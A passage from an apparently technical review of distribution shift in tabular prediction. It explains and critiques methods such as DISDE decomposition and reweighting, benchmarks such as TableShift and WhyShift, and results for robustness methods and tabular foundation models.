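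Even those smaller values are doubtful, because the base-rate column is also too large. The public insurance task has base rates of 22.4% and 63.6% in its two groups, which gives an I(Y;E) of about 0.13 bits for samples of equal size, but the published figure is 0.412. For diabetes, the calculation gives 0.003 and the published figure is 0.048. The published values put the tasks in nearly the right order, but an estimator biased this far upward would give a "significant" shift on almost any task.

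Better estimates would still not show whether confounding explains the differences between groups. Two separate hidden factors, one affecting only the inputs and the other only the outcome, could change all four distributions without any confounding inside a group. A difference in how two places record the outcome could do the same. Reddy and colleagues got their candidate confounders by asking GPT-4o, a language model. The suggestions are plausible, but nobody has measured them in these data.

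They also offer a proof that, under hidden confounding, models should learn relationships specific to each group. For the case where the inputs cause the outcome, the proof assumes two things:

I(X;E|Y) ≥ I(X;E)  and  I(Y;E|X) ≤ I(Y;E)

The identity above implies that I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E) equals I(Y;E|X) − I(Y;E). The first assumption makes this difference zero or positive and the second makes it zero or negative, so both hold only when it is zero. The result therefore covers only a special case of hidden confounding.

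Their experiment with different sets of inputs is more useful. They trained models first on columns that clearly cause the outcome, then added columns that arguably cause it, and finally used every column. XGBoost's average accuracy on the held-out groups rose from 69.9% to 76.7% and then to 77.0%. Its accuracy on the training groups rose less, from 81.2% to 85.2%, so the average gap shrank from 11.3 points to 8.2. This is consistent with the extra columns acting as proxies for hidden differences between groups, but they may also be good predictors everywhere. More columns do not always help, since a simple neural network's accuracy on the held-out groups fell from 73.8% with the intermediate set to 73.3% with every column.

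### Matching and reweighting

If the data record an attribute such as age, a researcher can remove its contribution to the gap. One way is to give each row in the ID test set a weight:

weight = share of that age group in the held-out group ÷ its share in the training groups

For held-out group A above, young people get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and old people get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The reweighted ID error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%, the same as the error on group A, so the age mix accounts for the whole gap. For group B every weight is 1, and the 12-point gap remains. Matching works on the same principle, but it pairs each held-out person with a similar person from the training groups and drops anyone without a match.

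Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, used reweighting to find out which differences remain after adjusting for others. They worked with records from the same Boston hospital as TableShift's intensive-care tasks, and also predicted whether a stay would exceed three days. Their source group was 17,641 patients in general units, and their target group was 10,442 patients in cardiac units. They went through the variables in an assumed causal order:

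1. The cardiac patients were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units.
2. After weighting the groups to have the same ages and sexes, five of 30 other illnesses still differed in frequency.
3. After they balanced those illnesses too, treatments still differed.
4. After they balanced treatments as well, they found no significant difference in laboratory results and vital signs, or in how often stays exceeded three days.

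The researchers call this a compound shift because the type of unit is directly linked to several variables. The likely common factor is the reason for admission, which was not among their model's inputs.

The same study also showed that a remedy that deals with only one attribute can widen the gap between groups. In the general units, the model's accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups, and adjusting its predictions to equalize error rates across ages cut this to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the difference was also about 7 points, but the same adjustment increased it to 11.4.

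Reweighting makes estimates less precise. With the weights for group A, an ID test set of 520 people, as in the voting task, gives an estimate about as precise as 160 unweighted people would. Reweighting also requires the groups to overlap. If hardly anyone over 65 has insurance other than Medicare, a handful of unusual patients will represent everyone over 65 in the held-out group.

Choosing which variables to adjust for is harder than calculating the adjustment. If excess weight causes diabetes and diabetes raises blood pressure, balancing the groups on diabetes removes part of the effect of weight on blood pressure. Weighting also can't balance a variable that nobody recorded. Schrouff and colleagues add that a test may miss a real difference when the sample is small, so finding none doesn't prove that a relationship is stable.

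### Crossing attributes and repeating the split

Another option is to cross two attributes and test the model on every combination. Suppose a model trains on people outside the South who finished high school, and has an error rate of 14% on new people from the same group. Its error rate is 16% on southerners who finished high school, 19% on non-southerners who didn't, and 26% on southerners who didn't. The separate increases are 2 and 5 points, which add up to 7, but the combined increase is 12. The remaining 5 points appear only when both attributes change.

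Liu and colleagues trained a model on white men and tested it on non-white women, which covers only two of the four combinations of sex and race. Results for white women and non-white men would show whether sex or race mattered more for the model's errors.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) pairs each yes-or-no attribute with the label to form four groups. It reports the average and worst accuracy across the groups, both for people within one state and for transfers between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Measuring accuracy separately for positive and negative cases keeps a difference in base rates from being mistaken for a model failure, but it doesn't separate the attribute from whatever is correlated with it.

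Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so five attributes give 32, many of them small. People who share an attribute still differ in other ways. For example, southerners without a diploma may be older or poorer than northerners without one.

Holding out each region in turn lets a researcher compare accuracy across regions that differ in several ways. If accuracy drops most in the poorest regions regardless of their age mix, poverty is a more likely cause than age. But the census data have only ten regions, which is too few to separate the effects of income, age, industry and policy when they vary together.

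### Measuring the whole bundle

The total drop in accuracy is still the right number for estimating how accurate a model will be in use, because all these differences affect it at once. A hospital that starts applying a length-of-stay model to Medicare patients, for example, will treat people who are older, have more illnesses and take more medicines. Adjusting for age would remove some of the difficulty the hospital will face.

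For this purpose, nobody needs to know whether age or disability caused the drop, just as a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But the cause matters to a developer who wants to reduce the drop, because groups A and B require different data.

The total also applies only to a bundle like the one in the test, and a group's bundle can change over time. The Boston records date from 2001 to 2012, and Medicare's membership has changed since then. USAFacts' *How many people are on Medicare* shows that the share of members aged 65 or over rose from 84% in 2015 to 90% in 2025, so Medicare patients now include proportionally fewer younger people with disabilities. Parts of the South, the region held out in the voting task, have also changed. S&P Global (2025) reports that Florida and Georgia halved the gap between their incomes and the national median in five years.

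## Dividing the drop between changed inputs and changed outcomes

Reweighting by age shows how much of a drop comes from a difference in age, but real groups differ in many columns at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky, introduces Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE), which extends the idea to all the inputs together. It divides a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to different kinds of people in the held-out group and a part due to different outcomes for similar people.

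We can compare outcomes only for kinds of people who appear in both groups. DISDE therefore makes the comparison on a shared distribution, s(x), which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs in the training groups and q(x) is the distribution in the held-out group.

### How DISDE works

1. Measure the model's error on unseen rows from the training groups and on rows from the held-out group.
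2. Pool the two sets of rows and train a second model, the domain classifier, to tell from the inputs which set a row came from. It doesn't see the outcomes.
3. Weight the rows. Let π(x) be the classifier's probability that a row with inputs x comes from the held-out group. If the two sets are the same size, a training-group row gets the weight π(x) and a held-out row gets 1 − π(x), so a row counts for more if it resembles the other group. A correction handles sets of different sizes.
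4. Calculate the model's weighted error on each set. The two results estimate its error on the shared distribution, once with the training groups' outcomes and once with the held-out group's.

Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on people with inputs x in the training groups, and R_Q(x) its error rate on people with the same inputs in the held-out group. If E_P, E_S and E_Q are averages over the training, shared and held-out distributions of inputs, then

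E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle bracket is the Y|X term because only the outcomes change in it. Only the inputs change in the other two brackets, from the training distribution to the shared one in the first and from the shared distribution to the held-out one in the last.

In this invented example, age is the only input, and the model's error rate differs between the groups only for old people.

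| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training groups | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Share of held-out group | 10% | 30% | 60% | |
| Share of shared distribution | 26.7% | 46.7% | 26.7% | |
| Model's error in training groups | 10% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Model's error in held-out group | 10% | 20% | 45% | 34% |

The domain classifier gives a young person a 14% chance of coming from the held-out group and an old person an 86% chance, so an old person in the training groups gets six times the weight of a young one. On the shared distribution, the model's error is 20% with the training groups' outcomes and 24% with the held-out group's. The 19-point rise in error therefore splits into 5 points for moving from the training inputs to the shared ones, 4 points for changed outcomes, and 10 points for moving from the shared inputs to the held-out ones.

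Cai and colleagues suggest a different response to each result. If the loss appears between the training and shared distributions, the held-out group has more of the people the model already predicted poorly, and reweighting the training data may help. If the Y|X term is large, they suggest collecting labelled data from the new group or adding columns. If most of the loss appears between the shared and held-out distributions, the model is failing on kinds of people who were rare in the training data, and they suggest collecting data on them.

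The Y|X term measures how much changed outcomes affect the error rate, and this effect can be small even when the change is large. The term would be zero in the earlier hypertension example because the extra errors and extra correct predictions cancelled out.

### The choice of inputs

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a shift they created by leaving education out of a model's inputs. They trained the model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to Y|X shift, with a standard error of about one point, and 2.1 points to differences in the inputs.

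When Cai and colleagues added education back to the inputs and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Nothing about employment in either state had changed, and the Y|X shift had come from the missing column. A missing column is always a possible explanation for a large Y|X term, but the term doesn't identify which column is missing. Cai and colleagues knew it was education because they had removed it.

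The method also works with other variables in place of the full set of inputs x, such as the outcome. The middle term then becomes the change in the model's error within each class, and the other two terms measure the effect of the base rate. In TableShift's childhood lead task, where the models predict "no" for nearly everyone, this version would attribute the whole 5-point drop to the base rate. The usual version has to attribute the same drop to changes in p(x), p(y|x) or both.

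The drop can also be divided using a neural network's internal representation in place of the inputs. Cai and colleagues did this for DANN, a method that trains a network on satellite images so that its representations of training and test images are hard to tell apart. DANN reduced the drop due to changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the drop due to changed outcomes rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the model did no better on the test images than one trained in the ordinary way. Making the representations of two groups alike can give similar representations to examples with different outcomes.

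### WhyShift's results

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE on a much larger scale in WhyShift, using five datasets. Three contain census data and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved home in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a taxi journey will take at least 30 minutes and whether a traffic accident will cause a long delay. Each setting has one source, such as California, and usually several targets, such as the other states and Puerto Rico.

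For every pair, they tuned an XGBoost model on the source, measured its drop in accuracy on the target and calculated the share due to Y|X shift. These are the six natural pairs that they chose to illustrate a range of shifts:

| Task | Source and target | Drop in points | Share due to Y\|X shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
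| Taxi journeys | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the overall result. Its introduction states that 169 pairs had drops of more than 8 points and that 80% of these drops were mainly due to Y|X shift. The results section gives 87.2% for the same 169 pairs. An appendix shows that 169 is the total number of pairs in these settings, including those with small drops: 50 targets for each of the three census tasks, 13 for accidents, three for taxis and three for later years.

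The 87.2% must therefore refer only to pairs with drops above 8 points. No whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2%, which supports this reading. Liu and colleagues also report that Y|X shift accounted for more than 60% of the drop in 70.2% of these pairs. Both percentages would fit a total of 47 pairs, with Y|X shift accounting for more than half the drop in 41 of them and more than 60% in 33. The appendix gives a calculation for the 87.2% but not for the 80%, so 87.2% is the figure to use.

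In about a sixth of the large drops, the Y|X share is between 50% and 60%, close enough to 50% for estimation error to matter. If the Y|X term has a standard error of one point, as it did for West Virginia and Maryland, the share of an 8-point drop has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. An error of that size still could not reduce the 87% finding to a minority.

It is less clear how far the finding extends. The full benchmark has 22 settings. For the 12 that compare census data across states, the published counts add up to 283 pairs with drops of more than 5 points, and Y|X shift accounts for most of the drop in 255 of them (90%). But changed inputs account for most of the drop in all four between-year comparisons with drops that large, and in most of the accident pairs when the source is California, Florida or Minnesota. The accident counts may be unreliable, because the paper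 lists 31 pairs for California, which has only 13 targets.

The result therefore applies mainly to moving a census model from one state to another. The pairs overlap heavily because the 12 settings reuse the same states, so an unusual target such as Puerto Rico can count up to 12 times. None of these targets is a demographic group like those TableShift holds out. Liu and colleagues' own splits by sex and race had low relative regret, so Y|X shift may not predominate for groups defined by education or body mass as it does between states.

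### California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues report that the income model's accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. About 9 points of that drop (89%) came from people with similar recorded inputs having different incomes in the two places.

The base rates make this plausible. About 41% of the Californians in the data earn over $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. Always predicting an income of $50,000 or less would be right 89% of the time in Puerto Rico, which is 18 points better than the model trained in California. That model must be predicting high incomes for many Puerto Ricans who would earn more in California with the same jobs and education.

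Liu and colleagues also wanted to know which people were responsible. Their algorithm begins with the same domain classifier and weights as DISDE and then adds three steps:

1. Train one model on the source and another on the target, weighting both sets of rows toward the shared distribution.
2. For each row, calculate how far the two models' predictions differ.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts this difference from the inputs. The branches with the largest differences describe the people whose outcomes depend most on which group they belong to.

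For XGBoost, the tree picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. For a simple neural network, it picked out college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than about 35 hours. The two descriptions are similar, which suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on the model.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether this knowledge could guide data collection. They trained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost on 20,000 Californian rows plus 250 labelled rows from Puerto Rico, either chosen at random or drawn only from the region the tree had found. Rows from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than random rows did, although the added rows made up only about 1% of the training data in both cases. Rows from the region also helped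 when they repeated the experiment with 100, 200 and 300 added rows.

The comparison doesn't count the labelled rows from Puerto Rico needed to find the region. One of the two models trains on those rows, and a developer who has them could add them to the training data directly. Liu and colleagues also found that XGBoost and LightGBM easily overfitted when the target sample was small, so they used a random forest to find the region in that experiment. A fairer test would give both strategies the same total number of labels, including those used in the search.

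Liu and colleagues added a column for English proficiency from the census data, because the jobs in the region involve a lot of communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and all 22 methods they compared did better in Puerto Rico. This is the study's best evidence that a missing column caused much of the Y|X shift.

The improvement from adding a column for English proficiency doesn't prove that English itself explains the difference in pay. Proficiency is a marker for other things, such as where people grew up and which employers they can work for, and a model may use it to recognise people who resemble Puerto Ricans. Even with the new column, the model's accuracy in Puerto Rico was 79.7%, still well below that of always predicting "no". The column also made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, where the drop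 was 9.9 points and Y|X shift accounted for 65% of it.

### TableShift's distances

Gardner and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about TableShift. They suggest that the part of the drop not explained by in-distribution accuracy and the change in base rate may come mainly from covariate shift rather than concept shift (Y|X shift). They call this finding exploratory and say it needs further analysis.

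It relies on two distances between each task's ID and OOD test sets. For covariate shift, they use the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one dataset into the other. For concept shift, they propose a "Frechet dataset distance". They train a neural network on the training groups, feed it the inputs from each test set and record the activations, the numbers that one of its internal layers produces. If μ is the average activation vector for a test set and Σ is the covariance matrix, the distance is

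‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

The second distance measures only changes in the inputs, as one network represents them, because activations depend only on x. Suppose a held-out group has exactly the same inputs as the training groups, but every yes/no outcome is reversed. The network produces the same activations for both groups, so the distance is zero, even though this is the largest possible change in p(y|x).

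The covariate distance isn't a pure measure of p(x) either, because the dataset distance normally accounts for how the inputs are distributed within each class, and so depends partly on the labels. The measure meant for outcomes doesn't use the labels.

Gardner and colleagues' main evidence is that the two distances have a correlation of 0.99 across the 15 tasks. Nearly all of that comes from the two intensive-care tasks, whose distances are in the tens of billions:

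| Task | Covariate distance | "Concept" distance |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care mortality | 64,479,092,736 | 42,639,188,407 |
| Intensive-care length of stay | 56,439,324,672 | 47,042,729,585 |
| College completion | 43,566 | 2,117 |
| Tutoring | 24,055 | 1,137 |
| Unemployment | 75 | 13,389,513 |
| Income | 31 | 1.4 |
| Public health insurance | 5.8 | 4.1 |

Without those two tasks, the correlation is −0.13. The ranking of the tasks is more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across all 15, but this would be expected because both distances respond to changes in the inputs.

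The huge distances probably reflect the units of some columns. A distance grows with the scale of its inputs, so a few laboratory measurements with very large values could outweigh everything else. The distances have little relation to how much accuracy drops. Accuracy falls by 14.5 points on the public insurance task, where the covariate distance is 5.8, but by only 3.4 points on length of stay, where the distance is 56 billion. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between either distance and the shift gaps.

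Even a sound correlation between two kinds of shift would not show which of them reduces accuracy. The suggestion about covariate shift could still be right for some of the tasks, but these distances are not evidence for it. Running DISDE on the TableShift tasks would test it more directly, at least where the groups overlap, because the held-out rows already have labels.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) reuse the distances anyway in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, which tests a neural network for tables on three TableShift tasks and six WhyShift settings. They cut each dataset to at most 50,000 rows, but their distances for the TableShift tasks match Gardner and colleagues' to the second decimal place. They also repeat the figure given for the change in the diabetes base rate, which seems to be the figure for hypertension. They describe DISDE as a way to separate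 changed inputs from changed outcomes, and run it with the WhyShift software.

### The share depends on the order

DISDE makes one choice among several about how to divide a drop. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a version with only two terms. It first changes the inputs from the training distribution to the held-out one while keeping the training outcomes, and then changes the outcomes:

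E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P]

A researcher could also change the outcomes first and the inputs second. With the three age groups in the earlier example, these choices give very different answers for the same 19-point rise in error:

| Method | Points due to inputs | Points due to outcomes | Share due to Y\|X shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDE | 15 | 4 | 21% |
| Inputs first | 10 | 9 | 47% |
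| Outcomes first | 17.5 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Average of the two orders | 13.75 | 5.25 | 28% |

The four methods disagree because the model's error rises only for old people, who are rare in the training groups and common in the held-out group. Neither change alone would reduce performance as much. If the extra error were the same at every age, all four methods would give the same answer.

The average in the last row is a Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total fairly between causes that interact. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Shapley values because a mechanism's contribution depends on when it shifts relative to the others. These mechanisms include the scanner that took an image and the protocol for labelling it. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but it is still a convention, and it requires an estimate of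 the model's error under combinations that nobody has observed.

That requirement is the main argument for DISDE. Changing the inputs first requires an estimate of how often the model would be wrong about people in the held-out group if they had the training groups' outcomes. The data can't support that estimate where the training groups contain no similar people. DISDE compares outcomes only where both groups have rows, so its Y|X term is easier to estimate but applies to fewer people. Cai and colleagues found that other definitions of the shared distribution led to much the same conclusions. Their comparison did not include the two-term versions, so it doesn't show how much WhyShift's 87.2% depends on the method.

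### Groups with little or no overlap

If the attribute used to hold out a group stays among the inputs, the two groups have no inputs in common, so p(x)q(x) is zero everywhere and no shared distribution exists. This problem mostly doesn't arise with pairs of states. A perfect domain classifier would give every row a weight of zero. Software could still produce a decomposition if an imperfect classifier gave some rows small positive weights, but the numbers would come from the classifier's mistakes.

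In another experiment, Cai and colleagues left a large gap in the training data by training an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, then tested it on people of all ages. DISDE attributed 17.2 points of the drop to the move from shared to target inputs and almost none to Y|X shift.

This was correct, because the researchers had created the shift by selecting on age. However, the Y|X term compared outcomes only among people aged 25 or under. If older people's jobs had depended on their education in a completely different way, the term would still have been close to zero, and the extra errors would have counted as a change in inputs. A small Y|X term is therefore weak evidence that outcomes are stable for a held-out group, unless most of the group has counterparts in training.

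DISDE can compare groups on only some of the inputs, so a researcher can leave out the splitting column even if the model uses it. This creates overlap between the groups' inputs, but any effect of the splitting attribute, such as disability in the public insurance task, then counts as Y|X shift.

Dropping the column doesn't always create much overlap. The American Community Survey also asks about difficulties with hearing, sight and memory, and if those answers are among the inputs, they will identify many disabled people. In the length-of-stay task, age nearly determines who has Medicare. Tasks split by region, such as voting, food stamps and income, should be easier to decompose, since most kinds of people live in every region.

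If the domain classifier can tell the groups apart almost perfectly, the shared distribution depends on a few unusual people. Alongside the decomposition, researchers should report the classifier's c-statistic and the share of held-out people who have reasonably similar counterparts in the training groups.

DISDE also needs outcomes from the held-out group. Cai and colleagues have in mind a developer with enough labelled rows to evaluate a model on that group but too few to train a new one. Benchmarks already include these labels, but a developer who has never collected data on a group can't calculate the Y|X term. The method compares only two distributions at a time, so the nine training regions in a TableShift task would have to count as one group. It also works only for measures that average over rows, such as overall accuracy, and not for the accuracy of the worst-performing subgroup.

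### Tests and finer explanations

A different approach is to test whether each distribution has changed at all. DetectShift, a framework by Felipe Maia Polo, Rafael Izbicki and colleagues, tests separately for changes in p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x). Such tests are useful with small samples, where an apparent difference may be noise. With hundreds of thousands of census rows, a test will detect differences too small to affect a model. A significant result also doesn't show how much the change reduced accuracy, so the tests can't replace a decomposition.

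Several recent methods try to identify which people or columns account for a drop in accuracy. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* introduces SHIFT, a procedure that first tests whether changed inputs or changed outcomes have caused a large loss of accuracy in any subgroup, then looks for a small set of variables that could explain the loss. This could help with a mixed held-out group such as the one in TableShift's diabetes task.

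*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) focuses on p(y|x). Its method, SGShift, searches for the features that contribute to the change in outcomes, without requiring the researcher to choose suspects in advance. In the California example, it might identify occupation or education, as the decision tree did, but it could not identify English proficiency unless that column were added to the data.

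*ShapShift* criticises the division into changed inputs and changed outcomes as too coarse, and instead breaks down changes in a model's predictions by subgroup. Predictions depend only on the inputs, so a developer can study them before any outcomes from the new group are available. This also means that an explanation of changed predictions can miss a Y|X shift entirely. If two groups have the same inputs, a fixed model makes the same predictions for both, even if those predictions are accurate for only one group.

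## What the splits show about models and training methods

A held-out-group split tests every model on the same people, so researchers can use it to compare models even when they can't say why accuracy falls. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on TableShift in 2023. Four were standard baselines: the tree models XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a simple neural network. Five were neural networks designed for tables. The other ten were training methods meant to make a model more robust, such as:

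- **DRO** (distributionally robust optimization), which trains for the worst reweighting of the training rows within a set limit.
- **Group DRO**, which gives extra weight to whichever training domain has the highest error. Label Group DRO does the same with outcome classes in place of domains.
- **IRM** (invariant risk minimization), which looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is best in every training domain.
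- **VREx** (risk extrapolation), which penalizes differences in error between training domains.
- **CORAL**, which makes a network's representations of different domains more alike, as DANN does.

### TableShift's comparison

No method consistently outperformed the boosted trees. Gardner and colleagues divided each method's OOD accuracy on each task by the best OOD accuracy that any method achieved on that task. CatBoost averaged 99.4%. FT-Transformer, a neural network, came second with 96.8%, just ahead of XGBoost and LightGBM with 96.4%, and VREx came last with 87.6%.

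CatBoost's lead over the other two tree models should be interpreted with some caution. About half of the gap between XGBoost and CatBoost comes from the home-equity task, where XGBoost matched the constant classifier's 43.1% and CatBoost reached 58.2%. The splits were also chosen using the other two models, but not CatBoost.

They also found weak evidence that robustness methods narrow the shift gap, but only by lowering ID accuracy. This evidence comes from averages over the tasks with several training domains, where the MLP has a gap of −7.1 points and Group DRO, which trains the same kind of network, has a gap of −4.1.

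However, the averages cover different tasks. The MLP's average includes the tutoring task, which has the largest drop in the benchmark, but Group DRO's does not. The table below gives the averages recalculated over the nine tasks that have results for all these methods.

| Method | Published average gap | ID accuracy, nine shared tasks | OOD accuracy, nine shared tasks | Gap, nine shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
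| CatBoost | −6.8 | 85.3 | 81.8 | −3.5 |
| LightGBM | −7.5 | 84.7 | 80.3 | −4.4 |
| MLP | −7.1 | 83.5 | 79.5 | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | −4.1 | 83.2 | 79.1 | −4.1 |
| CORAL | −4.7 | 82.4 | 77.7 | −4.7 |
| IRM | −5.1 | 80.0 | 74.9 | −5.1 |
| VREx | −6.6 | 78.6 | 72.0 | −6.6 |

On the same tasks, Group DRO's gap is no smaller than the MLP's. All six domain generalization methods have larger gaps than the MLP and are less accurate on both test sets. Of the three remaining robustness methods, two have smaller gaps than the MLP, but by less than 0.2 points. The apparent trade-off between ID accuracy and robustness came mostly from leaving the hardest task out of some of the averages.

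A trade-off does appear on some individual tasks. On the income task, Label Group DRO is 0.9 points less accurate than the MLP on the ID test set but 0.5 points more accurate in New England, the held-out region. A likely reason is that high incomes are more common in New England, and a method that gives more weight to the rarer class tends to predict high income more often.

Gardner and colleagues combined Group DRO with three of the neural networks designed for tables, on five tasks, to test whether the robustness methods would do better with a stronger network. They found little or no evidence of smaller gaps, and OOD accuracy was often higher with ordinary training.

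### Does higher ID accuracy mean higher OOD accuracy?

Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving a model's ID accuracy is likely to improve its OOD accuracy. If so, a developer with no data on a new group could choose the model with the highest ID accuracy.

WhyShift (Liu et al.) examined the same relationship within one shift at a time. Across its natural shifts, the R² of a linear fit between source and target accuracy ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. Some single shifts therefore fit a line better than TableShift's pooled results, which have an R² of 0.66 (a correlation of 0.81), while others hardly fit one at all.

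The two findings are compatible because the pooled correlation, like the pooled regression on base rates, partly reflects how easy each task is for every model. It can be high even if the models are in random order within each task, so it may not help a developer who is choosing among several models for one task.

On the voting task, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy also depends heavily on two weak methods. It is about 0.95 across all 19 methods but falls to 0.23 without IRM and VREx, which almost always predict that people voted. The other 17 methods have ID accuracies between 86% and 90%, measured on only 520 people, so much of their order is probably due to chance. ID accuracy can therefore be used to identify the methods that learned almost nothing, but it is little help in predicting which of the others will do best in the South.

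In the home-equity task, choosing a model by ID accuracy would have been a serious mistake. The ResNet network has the highest ID accuracy, 74.8%, but is right about only 43.1% of the held-out borrowers. CatBoost has an ID accuracy of 72.7% and an OOD accuracy of 58.2%. It gets about six fewer of the 278 ID borrowers right than ResNet does, but its accuracy on the held-out group is 15 points higher.

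### Tabular foundation models

Since TableShift appeared, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. They take a new task's labelled rows as input and predict the unlabelled rows without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on the home-equity, childhood lead and voting tasks. The nine were four versions of TabPFN, two versions of TabICL, Mitra, LimiX and TabFM.

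The researchers gave each model the training rows as labelled examples, kept its default settings and measured ROC-AUC on the two test sets. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest falls on childhood lead and the smallest on voting. They conclude that these models have no inherent robustness to distribution shift.

ROC-AUC is a sensible choice for the lead task, where TableShift's models could not be distinguished by accuracy. But the ID test set contains only about 43 children with high lead levels. If a model's ROC-AUC there is between 0.8 and 0.9, its standard error is roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so even a fall of 0.060 is at most about two standard errors from zero. Repeating the test with five random seeds, as Loza and colleagues did, doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the children stay the same. For the same reason, nine models that all do worse are not nine independent confirmations.

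Several of the study's claims are hard to reconcile with its own results or with TableShift:

- It describes the home-equity split as label shift, although the split divides borrowers by an outside risk estimate. It then names label shift as the most important type for these models, although the largest falls were on childhood lead. Strict label shift wouldn't change ROC-AUC at all.
- It reports that every model did worse on every held-out group, but its comparison of pretraining methods includes some negative falls, meaning that a model did slightly better on the held-out group.
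- Its voting data have 37,548 training rows, nine times as many as the original task's 4,159, and it gives no explanation. The voting results therefore can't be compared directly with TableShift's.
- It groups TabFM with models pretrained on real data, but describes it elsewhere as pretrained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. This weakens its comparison of real and synthetic pretraining, in which the average falls were 0.019 and 0.012.

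Memory limits also made the comparison uneven. TabFM and LimiX have no voting results, LimiX could use only some of the training rows for childhood lead, and Mitra accepts at most 10,000 rows. Loza and colleagues single out Mitra as especially sensitive to shift, but on the lead task it may simply have had fewer training rows than most of the other models.

The study reports that models with higher ID scores tend to have higher OOD scores on all three tasks. But on home-equity credit, the two TabICL models had the best OOD scores with only moderate ID scores. The study includes no boosted trees, so it can't show how foundation models compare with those older methods on these splits. Cheng and colleagues had already tested TabPFN v2 on three TableShift tasks in 2025, although the study describes itself as the first of its kind.

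### Language-model embeddings

A language model might help with Y|X shift by supplying knowledge that the table lacks. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on census data in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. For each of three tasks (predicting income, residential moves and public health insurance coverage), they trained on each of 51 state-level areas and tested on each of the other 50, giving 3 × 51 × 50 = 7,650 shifts.

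Their method has three steps:

1. Write each row as text, with a short description of the task followed by sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]".
2. Pass the text through a language model, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, which turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers called an embedding.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embedding.

One study compared an embedding method with boosted trees, DRO methods and other models, 22 algorithms in all. Among shifts where the best method led the second-best by more than one percentage point, the embedding method won 85% for income, 78% for moving home and 45% for public insurance.

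Training the small network further on 32 labelled rows from the target state raised the figures to 86%, 86% and 56%. The extra training helped most where Y|X shift was strongest. On the 500 worst shifts for public insurance, it improved performance by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 1.2 points over all 2,550.

These results are promising, though the measure favours a method that wins clearly on some shifts and loses narrowly on many others. Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement from embeddings alone as inconsistent. The comparison with TabPFN was also uneven, because TabPFN received 1,024 of the 20,000 labelled rows available from the source state.

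The setup is also easier than TableShift's, because even the version without extra training used 32 labelled target rows to choose its settings. On the moving-home and public-insurance tasks, splitting 64 labelled target rows evenly between training and choosing settings worked better than using all 64 to choose settings.

Adding an embedding of Wikipedia's text on each state's economy also raised the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The average improvement for public insurance was 1.4 points. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a missing column can cause much of the Y|X shift between places. Zeng and colleagues note, however, that finding the right information took considerable effort.

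### Models that use only causal features

Another idea is to remove inputs instead of adding them. A symptom may predict a disease well in one group and poorly in another, perhaps because doctors record it differently. If the causes of the disease act the same way in every group, a model that uses only those causes should carry over better to new groups.

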